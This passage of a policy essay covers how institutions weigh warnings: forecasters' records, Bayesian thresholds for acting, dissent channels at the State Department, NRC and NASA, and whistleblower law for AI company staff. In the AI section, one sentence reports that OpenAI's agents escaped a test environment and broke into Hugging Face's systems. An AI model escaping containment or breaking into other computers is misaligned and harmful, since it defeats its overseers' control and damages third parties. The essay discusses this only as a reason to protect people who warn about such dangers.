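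The researchers examined seven of these surveys, from 2002 to 2005. They called a forecast or an outcome extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. According to Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, forecasters who correctly predicted more of the extreme outcomes tended to have larger errors overall, with a correlation of 0.53. One of these forecasters, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after a maker of $250 jeans told him it could not keep up with demand. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that he had ranked 43rd and 49th of 55 forecasters in the two previous periods.

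Extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to a single clue predict such events often, and are sometimes right.

Suppose a crash happens in 5% of years. Careful forecasters predict 20% of crashes and give a false alarm in 1% of quiet years. Bold forecasters know nothing useful and predict a crash in 30% of years, at random. If there are equal numbers of each, 60% of those who correctly predict a crash will be bold. The next time one of these successful forecasters predicts a crash, the chance of being right is about 7%, compared with about 8% for a forecaster with no known record. Careful forecasters are right 51% of the time when they predict a crash, but a single success does not show that a forecaster is careful.

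Nouriel Roubini was one of the few economists who foresaw the 2008 crisis, but two of his forecasts for 2009 were far off. He warned the IMF in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession, and an economist who was there later said he had "sounded like a madman", according to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and it ended the year near $80. That March he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it closed above 1,115, according to Econlib. These misses do not make his 2006 warning any worse, but they suggest that officials should have judged his 2009 forecasts on their evidence and not on his fame.

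Daily Speculations objects that the survey covers only three years, and that boldness alone could produce the correlation. Both objections are right, though the second is close to the researchers' own explanation. A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured accuracy mostly on routine figures in ordinary times. A forecaster who is mediocre at predicting inflation could still be worth consulting about crashes if checking a false alarm takes little effort.

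### What a review can and cannot tell

If neither persistence nor a past success identifies the correct warnings, somebody has to examine the evidence. Even a good review leaves a lot of doubt when most warnings are wrong. Suppose that 2% of warnings from unknown sources are correct, and that reviewers pass 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 warnings, they pass 16 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so a warning that passes has a 14% chance of being correct.

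Now suppose that 6% of warnings from high-status sources are correct. The same review raises that figure to 34%. The agency then asks an independent team to repeat the key analysis. The team confirms 80% of correct warnings and 4% of wrong ones, so a confirmation is 20 times as likely when the warning is correct, a *likelihood ratio* of 20.

| Chance that the warning is correct | Unknown source | Source of high standing |
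|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2% | 6% |
| After it passes the review | 14% | 34% |
| After another team confirms it | 77% | 91% |
| After another team fails to confirm it | 3% | 10% |

Confirmation narrows the gap from 20 points to about 14, and a second independent confirmation would raise both figures above 98%. Good tests matter most to unknown sources, who start with the least trust.

The 2% and 6% figures are invented, and few institutions could supply real ones because most do not record how the warnings they receive turn out. The share of warnings that prove correct also varies greatly between subjects. About 30% of American tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, a far higher share than a regulator could expect among the warnings it receives by mail. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* also found that political experts consistently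 overestimated the chance of bad events in American democracy.

Officials also have to decide which past warnings to compare a new one with. Most letters from outsiders are probably wrong, but Markopolos's came from a financial professional and included calculations that anyone could check, and a larger share of such letters are probably right. The narrower group is the better comparison, though it will contain fewer past cases.

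A higher starting figure for high-status sources is reasonable only if they are right more often. In their workshops, Burgman and colleagues found that specialists' ratings of one another were only weakly related to accuracy, so a threefold difference between the starting figures for high- and low-status sources in the same field may well be too large.

### How sure an institution needs to be

Whether 14% is enough depends on what the institution proposes to do. Let *C* be the cost of a response, *L* the loss that it would prevent if the danger is real, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. The response costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Responding is therefore worthwhile when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which gives the action threshold:

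*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose an unknown engineer warns a roads agency that a bridge will collapse, and reviewers put the chance at 14%. A collapse would cost $200 million, and closing the bridge for repairs would cost $60 million. Closing it is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is above 60/200, or 30%, so the agency should leave it open for now.

An inspection costs $200,000. If it reliably shows whether the fault is real, the agency can close the bridge only when it needs to, and closing it then would save $140 million. An inspection is therefore worth its cost if the probability of a real fault is above 0.2/140, or about 0.14%. The actual probability is about a hundred times higher, so the agency should inspect the bridge.

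If a famous engineer sent the same letter, the review would put the chance at 34%, and the agency would close the bridge at once. The sender's name would change the decision even though the evidence is identical. A test would largely solve this problem, because even the imperfect one in the table would put the chance well above 30% for both engineers if it confirmed the warning, and well below 30% if it did not.

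By this reasoning, even an unread letter with a 2% chance of being right deserves an inspection. In practice, an agency will receive far more letters than its inspectors can follow up, so the main purpose of the review is to decide which bridges they visit first.

The agency may also not have time to wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who must choose between raising the alarm now and waiting for more information. The best choice depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, what the new signals add and what the decision-maker most wants to avoid. For a bridge, the agency can often take a useful intermediate step, such as banning heavy lorries until the inspectors have finished.

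### The epidemic that never came

In 1976 the American government overreacted to a warning about swine flu. That February a soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and laboratories found that he and several others had caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers, so it could clearly pass between people. Specialists thought it was related to the virus that killed more than half a million Americans in 1918 and 1919, and few people under 50 had any immunity.

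David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March, after consulting experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Injections began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had one within ten weeks. But nobody found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. In December the government stopped the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

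This warning came from the country's leading health officials, not a minority, and their standing probably made it harder to question. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the next administration in 1978 and found that experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, while Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" in his memo to his superiors.

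Even a 2% chance was enough to justify making a vaccine, because a much milder flu pandemic in 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans. But it was a weaker reason to vaccinate everyone before the virus had appeared anywhere else. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised Sencer's agency on vaccines, raised the possibility of storing the vaccine until there was a second outbreak, and Sabin later argued for this in public. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. This was a serious argument in March, but it was much weaker by October, after the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak.

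Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they needed to in March, when they could have ordered the vaccine and left the decision to use it until autumn. The warning was a well-founded reason to make the vaccine, but the evidence never justified treating an epidemic as likely.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A needless response can also have a hidden cost in warning fatigue. The research on tornadoes is divided.

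Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Ten years later, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The true share of false warnings in people's counties did not predict whether they said they took shelter, and most had little idea what it was.

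The first study measured real deaths, but places with many false warnings may differ in other ways. The second relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, which may be inaccurate. False alarms seem likely to make people respond less, though not so much that frequent warnings become useless. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, recommends including the uncertainty in every warning and explaining false alarms afterwards.

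Officials may react more strongly to a false alarm than the public does, because they remember who was wrong last time. In spring 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel called up some of its reserves at considerable expense. The head of Israeli military intelligence had said that war was unlikely, and when none came, confidence in his judgement grew. In October he again thought war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked.

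### Why some misses are unavoidable

The political scientist Richard Betts argues in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable even with better procedures, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms fade with time. He also argues that many proposed remedies solve old problems but create new ones. For example, if analysts always assumed the worst, they would miss fewer attacks but raise so many alarms that leaders would stop listening or run out of money responding.

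He also blames leaders more than analysts, since leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. A CIA review (2025) of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* includes a reply attributed to former secretary of state Henry Kissinger: "You warned me, but you did not convince me."

Some procedures catch more than others, though Betts is right that none will catch everything. American tornado forecasters once warned of more tornadoes while slowly reducing their false alarms. They had the advantage of seeing the results of thousands of warnings, whereas intelligence analysts get far less practice with surprise attacks.

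### A checklist for spotting the next Cassandra

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy tried to find a way to recognise correct warnings in advance. They call an expert who is right but ignored a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They acknowledge that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored. From seven past cases, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Madoff's fraud, they derived a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors covering the warning, the person giving it, the decision-makers and the critics. Garber (2017) notes in a review that users weigh these factors by judgement rather than by a formula.

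Clarke claimed in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that the attributes these experts share "should allow us to distinguish in advance" between a likely truth and baseless fearmongering. The case studies cannot support this, because in all of them the warner was right. For example, his checklist of attributes includes an off-putting personality. If 60% of correct warners are abrasive and so are 60% of wrong ones, abrasiveness doesn't help tell them apart. If only 20% of wrong ones are, it would raise a 2% chance of being right to about 6%. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires studying people who were wrong, and nobody seems to have tested the checklist on them.

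Many of the factors help explain why institutions ignore warnings, but not whether the warnings are right. Decision-makers may be too busy, for example, or unsure who is responsible. They may also doubt a danger because it has never happened before. Wrong warnings face the same obstacles, and most things that have never happened will not happen next year.

An investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor applied Clarke and Eddy's checklist to the Madoff case in *Book review* (2018), scoring the warner high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. The reviewer concluded that the complaints about Madoff would have received fairly low priority under the checklist. This was only one reader's scoring, but Clarke and Eddy built the checklist partly from the Madoff case, so it should have been an easy test. For several other warnings, the reviewer's answer was "maybe".

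Clarke and Eddy also applied the checklist to then-current worries, including pandemic disease, and COVID-19 arrived within three years. That is weak evidence for their method, because public health experts had been warning of a pandemic for decades. Their proposal for a small White House office to look into unusual warnings is easier to defend, because an office that costs little needs only a small chance of being useful. Bayesian Investor doubted that it would achieve much but thought it cheap enough to try.

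### What officials can judge beforehand

The most useful question about a warning is whether its evidence would look different if the danger were not real. Many honest investment firms are secretive, so the secrecy described in the anonymous informant's letter about Madoff was weak evidence of fraud. Markopolos's point about the options was much stronger evidence, because an honest manager would have struggled to explain it.

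Officials can also look at what the source has published on the exact subject. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked teams of researchers to predict social trends. Teams with a specialist in the topic did better, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Having published on the topic was associated with greater accuracy, but confidence was not. Judging sources by their publications on the subject is fairer than judging them by general fame, although it would still penalise a capable newcomer.

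How people respond to criticism is also informative. Clarke told an audience at MIT that genuine warners give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, MIT News reports. That impression comes from the same one-sided set of cases. A better reason to value the habit is that it lets other people check the claim. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored thousands of experts' predictions, told Freakonomics that the worst forecasters were dogmatic and mostly gave reasons that supported their own view. Officials can ask a source for the best argument against the warning and judge the answer.

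These features would be more trustworthy if someone tested them on old warnings, both right and wrong. Researchers could take complaints from an agency's files, remove the names and any hint of the outcome, ask reviewers to score them for each feature, and see which features were more common among the correct ones. They would have to leave out famous cases, which reviewers would recognise. The test would be easiest for an agency that receives thousands of complaints about ordinary frauds or faulty products. It would be much harder for warnings of war because, as Friedman (2025) explains in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, important national security events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and governments often classify the judgements that matter most.

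## Dissent channels inside government agencies

A dissent channel obliges senior officials to answer, as nobody at NASA had to when Rodney Rocha asked for pictures of *Columbia*.

A complete dissent channel has rules that specify who may use it, who must read a dissent, how soon they must respond and whether they must answer in writing. The rules also let dissenters appeal if they are overruled, forbid reprisals and specify who can read the file afterwards. An ordinary open-door policy lets staff raise anything with any manager, but it usually has no rules beyond who may use it, so a manager can listen to a concern without acting on it.

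The table compares dissent channels at three American agencies. The first column is based on *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's staff manual, and the Congressional Research Service (2017) gives the same reply times. The second is based on a directive from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2023), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, and the third on NASA's rules for managing projects.

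| Part | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC differing professional opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | American employees, but not contractors | Employees and contractors | Anyone on a project team |
| Who receives it | The Secretary of State and a few other senior officials | A panel of specialists, then a senior manager | The next level of managers and of technical authorities |
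| Deadline | Normally 30 to 60 working days | 135 working days, cut to between 11 and 21 in March 2026 | None fixed |
| Written answer | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Yes |
| Appeal | None | Employees can appeal to the agency's top manager or the commissioners | Up to the Administrator |
| Protection | Ban on reprisals, and secrecy | Ban on reprisals, and a manager can file for someone who wants confidentiality | Staff can file anonymously |
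| Publication | No | If the dissenter asks and managers agree | Not routine |

The State Department's channel has the most senior readers, but nobody independent examines the dissent.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. President Richard Nixon phoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them, but they kept their jobs, as Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In February 1971 the department gave its officers a right to dissent, but did not say who would read their objections. Instructions that November stressed that dissent should stay "in-house", at least at first. The Open Forum, an association of younger officers, complained that nobody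 was required to act on dissents. In April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on strategy, responsible for distributing and answering them.

Under the 1998 rules, a diplomat should first try the ordinary routes. If those fail, the diplomat can write a cable or memo without anyone's approval. An ambassador who receives one must let it go to Washington promptly, even if he or she disagrees with it. Policy Planning sends copies at once to the Secretary and a few other senior officials, acknowledges the message within two working days and drafts a reply, which the chair of the Open Forum checks. Supervisors may not hold a dissent against its author in a performance review, and anyone who reveals the author's name faces discipline. The channel covers only foreign policy, so Policy Planning can reject a complaint about management. One weakness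 is that Policy Planning also helps make the policies that dissenters criticise.

Diplomats sent an average of almost nine dissent messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Most remain classified, so the famous cases are the ones that leaked or that the department released.

Archer Blood, the American consul in Dhaka, used the new right to dissent in April 1971, before the formal channel existed. He let his staff send a telegram that described the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh as genocide and urged the Nixon administration to help stop it. Nixon, who was using Pakistan's ruler as a secret go-between with China, did not change course, and Blood lost his post. Berndt and Holzer credit the telegram with winning support inside the department and helping to create the channel. But it failed to change policy because Nixon had other priorities, which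 a reply deadline would not have changed.

On 13 July 2021, 23 American staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a dissent cable warning that the Taliban were advancing fast, that the Afghan army could collapse and that Kabul might fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. They urged the United States to speed up its evacuation. Kabul fell on 15 August, so the signers were right about the danger and, if anything, too optimistic about the date. Only 23 working days had passed since they sent the cable, so a reply that met the channel's normal target of 30 working days could still have come too late. It is still unclear what the cable changed. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, told senators that he had factored the dissent into his thinking and actions. The day after the cable, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with American forces, but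 it must have been planning them already.

A later cable opposed the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 2025. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the diplomats' union, credits the cable with prompting congressional inquiries, but the administration still dismantled USAID. One signer was proud of having taken a stand, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". Another said the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed.

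Berndt and Holzer argue that dissents have led officials to adapt policies and shift timetables, and that some influenced how leaders saw the same problem years later. They also list early dissents that now look prescient, including some on Zaire and on the Soviet economy, but they do not say how many now look mistaken. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders cannot check the claims of impact because the recent examples are still classified. The Congressional Research Service was more doubtful. It found the effects hard to judge because the messages are secret, and noted that the few known ones had rarely changed policy.

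### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The channel still formally exists. The State Department manual's rule on public statements, revised in January 2026, mentions it and exempts its messages from the usual review. But new staff may not hear of it, since Raw Story's *US diplomacy faces 'crisis' as morale plummets under Trump*, relaying a New York Times article, reports that orientation training no longer covers it. Another chapter of the manual, *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), has only an "under review" note where it should describe Policy Planning and the Open Forum. Most other entries in that chapter are blank too, so this is weak evidence that anyone was targeting dissent.

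A more important change came in 2025, when the department replaced a diversity criterion for hiring and promotion with one called "fidelity". A senior official thought it "unbelievable" that fidelity was not already a criterion, according to *Rubio-run State Department dumps Biden-era DEI hiring criteria, replaces with 'fidelity'* (Phillips, 2025). *Fidelity, Dissent and Hypocrisy*, by Nepal, objects to the criterion's instruction to resolve uncertainty in favour of "fidelity to one's chain of command". The objection is sound, although Nepal is an officer of the diplomats' union, which is in open conflict with the administration. A diplomat who suspects that a policy will fail is usually uncertain, and following the instruction would mean keeping quiet. The old ban on punishing dissent in performance reviews covers formal messages and offers little protection to someone who disagrees in a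 meeting.

The union also surveyed its members in August and September 2026 for *Trust is Gone* (AFSA, 2026). Some of the 1,061 who responded said that embassy reports had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. Unhappy members were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens. The most obvious check would have been the government's own 2025 survey of federal staff, but the government cancelled it (*The Foreign Service Journal*, 2025).

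### Two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with technical disputes, which are often easier to settle with evidence than disputes over foreign policy. The agency has separate procedures for disagreements before and after a decision. An employee who works on a draft can refuse to endorse it by filing a *non-concurrence* that explains why. A *differing professional opinion* challenges a position the agency has already adopted.

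An employee files a differing professional opinion on a form that describes the agency's position, the objection to it, the likely consequences of doing nothing and a proposed alternative. The employee also states how urgent the issue is and how much it matters for safety, and can suggest reviewers. Officials wanted much the same details from the IMF's warnings before 2008. The agency first tries to settle the matter informally. If that fails, specialists who had no part in the original decision examine the objection and report to a senior manager, who decides and explains why.

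Few employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its differing professional opinions process. According to NRC (2014), staff had filed 28 such opinions since 2004, and managers had decided 24 of them. Only 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process. People who had filed a non-concurrence were much less positive. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey in which three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt that colleagues had excluded them from work, and 25% thought they had missed promotions. The participants were a small group of volunteers, and some may have had poor reviews for other reasons. Even so, they knew the most about what happens to dissenters, and their colleagues would have heard their stories.

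A former manager of both programmes later wrote an internal study of reprisals that included answers from surveys in 2013 and 2016, Utility Dive reported. The NRC withheld some of the answers on privacy grounds, although the surveys were anonymous and voluntary, according to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that often criticises the agency.

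Dissenters may also doubt that the reviewers are independent. An NRC official named Pruett objected when the agency let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona run a reactor for up to 21 days, and later up to 62, with one emergency diesel generator out of action. These generators power the safety systems if the plant loses outside electricity. UCS's *NRC's Decision Making* reports that one of Pruett's nominees joined the review panel and management chose the other three members. A majority of the panel backed the agency. The majority may well have been right, but a dissenter has little reason to trust a panel picked mostly by the other side. Letting each side choose one member, and having those two choose a third, would be fairer.

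In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sped up its handling of staff dissents. It now aims to settle a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 working days, down from a target of 135 that it often missed, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59. Two trial cases took 7.5 days on average, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish, and the agency will use a new screening tool to direct more resources to the issues that matter most for safety. Congress and President Trump had pressed the agency to work faster, and Mike King, its top manager, said many dissents concerned minor matters.

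Faster answers would have helped the embassy staff in Kabul, and a slow process discourages people from filing. The screening tool is riskier because engineers often disagree about how dangerous a problem is, and an official who accepts the majority's view will give the dissent a low score and a short review. *Columbia*'s managers would probably have given the foam strike a low score. A second reviewer with no stake in the decision could check a sample of the low scores.

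### NASA after *Columbia*

The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident wanted engineers to be able to say no to managers, so it recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually divided this role among engineering, safety and health officials who report outside the project's chain of command.

Under the formal dissent process, a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask higher officials to review it. In a review, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and what each recommends. This makes it hard for a manager to reduce an objection to a footnote, as happened to the Energy Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

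In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that the shuttle *Discovery* was not ready to launch because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, but unlike *Columbia*'s managers, he knew who disagreed with him and why. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely in July, though that does not prove Griffin was right.

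Reviews of NASA's wider culture have been less encouraging. In 2005 seven members of the panel that checked its preparations to fly again wrote in a separate statement that NASA's leaders had not held the work to a high enough standard. In 2024 doubts about the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule prevailed, and NASA brought it home empty while its two astronauts stayed on the space station. But NASA's investigation of that flight, published in February 2026, criticised its leaders' decisions and found that arguments over the crew's return had become unprofessional. Engineers were evidently willing to disagree by then, but the way they did so may not have helped anyone weigh their evidence.

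### Intelligence reforms after Iraq

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created the post of director of national intelligence, requires the director to make someone responsible for *alternative analysis*, which means looking for other explanations of the same evidence. The law also requires someone to check that reports are objective and someone, usually called an ombudsman, to hear analysts' complaints about political pressure. In 2007 the director added written standards that require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and state how uncertain they are.

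The ombudsman has shown some independence. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, told Congress that politics had distorted work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that officials had toned down or delayed reporting on Russia, and that some analysts were reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disliked how the administration might use their work. The finding was unusually even-handed, but it came two months after the election.

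In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had said it was and had relied on that claim to deport people. The FBI partly disagreed, and the assessment named the FBI and explained its view, which is much better than the vague attribution to "some specialists" in 2002. But an aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had asked for changes so that nobody could use the assessment against her or the president. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

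The 2004 reforms improved how analysts record disagreements. They did much less to protect people who sign unwelcome conclusions, because senior officials can still remove them.

### Does an answer help a dissenter who loses?

Critics think these channels let staff feel heard and leaders look open-minded while the policy stays the same. The early history of the State Department's channel partly supports them. The Nixon administration told reporters that the channel would give ordinary diplomats more influence, a claim The Foreign Service Journal (2011) calls a distortion, while instructing staff to keep their objections private. Whether the promise of safety holds also depends on the government of the day. When diplomats used the channel in January 2017 to oppose a ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries, the White House press secretary issued what The Nation's *The History of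 the State Department's Dissent Channel* calls "a thinly veiled threat".

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found wide agreement among the NRC managers and staff he interviewed that the agency should keep both of its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. That is a decent reason to treat employees well but a weak defence of a warning system, since people with evidence would stop filing it if well-founded warnings never changed anything.

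An official who must give reasons in writing may notice that they are poor, and investigators can later compare them with what happened. The Kabul cable let a House committee ask what the department had known in July 2021, although members could read it only in 2023, after a subpoena and a threat of contempt. A record that outsiders can see only after a fight, or after 35 years, does little to make an official careful today. The NRC does better by publishing some files. Harrison also notes that the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre got better results in staff surveys after it made dissents much more visible.

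An objection is most useful if it reaches the decision-maker before the decision. A State Department rule on ordinary paperwork requires an office that cannot settle a disagreement with another office to send that office's written dissent up with the proposal. When Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff proposed changing how inspectors judge whether a problem is serious enough to report, one employee filed a formal objection, called a non-concurrence. The staff sent it to the commissioners with the proposal and a manager's response. The commissioners approved changes to the criteria, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The objection is not public, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether it had any effect.

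Even a full count of changed decisions would not show whether a channel works. Suppose staff file 100 dissents and ten of them are right. Good reviewers accept seven of those ten and five of the 90 wrong ones, so the agency changes 12 decisions. An agency that accepted 12 dissents at random would change just as many decisions but accept only about one of the ten correct dissents. To tell these agencies apart, someone has to check years later which dissenters were right.

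Hardly any agencies seem to measure how well their dissent channels work. Harrison's comparison covers NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the air traffic arm of the Federal Aviation Administration, none of which measured its channel's performance except through staff surveys. The NRC could use its own tracking systems to confirm complaints that the process was slow, but those systems held no data on the other concerns. The number of dissents doesn't show how well a channel works either, because it can fall both when managers start listening and when staff give up.

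The State Department's archive could help fill this gap. In 2018 the department declassified many of its oldest dissents and the replies to them, all at least 35 years old. Historians could use them for the kind of blind test described in the previous section, asking specialists in other regions to judge each dissent against its reply.

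## Warnings from staff of AI companies

Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a rule. Engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who think their agency is ignoring such a danger can therefore report it outside the agency. Engineers who see a similar danger at OpenAI, a private company, have much less protection. Yet staff at AI companies are often the first to learn what a new model can do, and they may be the only people who can warn anyone else.

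### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law developed largely in response to corporate scandals. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces two of the main statutes to the collapse of the energy company Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. No single federal law covers whistleblowers at private companies, and the existing laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct.

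That is adequate for fraud, which is a crime. It would not have suited a warning like Rodney Rocha's, since NASA's managers broke no law by declining to photograph *Columbia*'s wing. Many warnings about AI resemble Rocha's. Suppose an engineer thinks that a company's next model could escape from its test environment and break into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did at the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Testing a model with weak containment may be legal, so the engineer might have no offence to report before a break-in. Sayidali and her co-authors use much the same example and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who took such a warning to the government.

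Legislators can protect people who report a serious danger, whether or not it is illegal. They can also give companies safety duties, so that neglecting a danger becomes a breach that staff can report. California has done some of both, while the European Union has relied mainly on safety duties.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They warned of risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

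The signatories asked companies to stop making staff promise not to criticise them over risks, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to allow open criticism that did not reveal trade secrets, and not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other routes have failed.

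One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. The company backed down after the press reported this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that OpenAI also said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements, and that it set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Publicity helped Kokotajlo more than the law did, but few employees can count on a journalist covering their contracts.

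### What the law protects now

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The US Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
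| Who it covers | Employees who work on serious safety risks at companies training the largest models | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees, plus contractors in the 2026 version |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, or a breach of the law |
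| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or EU bodies, and the public in limited cases | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal costs | Compensation and other remedies under national law, with the burden of proof on the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

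SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high. A chatbot that harmed hundreds of teenagers one at a time would not reach it, so an employee who warned about the chatbot would need some other legal protection.

The law also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so it does not cover an engineer who maintains the servers and notices a danger. An older Californian law would still protect that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, which requires the biggest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but probably not for reporting a danger that the framework overlooked. This is an odd gap, because someone outside the safety team may be best placed to notice a danger that the team has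 overlooked.

SB 53 is stronger on proof. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Without such a rule, it is very hard for an employee to prove the company's motive. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in that position can prove retaliation. Because outsiders cannot tell who is right, their own use of the case also calls for caution.

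In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously. The Whistleblower Directive did not cover the AI Act for another eight months, so early users had only whatever protection other laws offered. The directive now protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report, including reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. Because the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, a warning that a company has ignored such a risk can count as a report of a breach. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so although someone in San Francisco can use the tool, a European ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against a dismissal in California.

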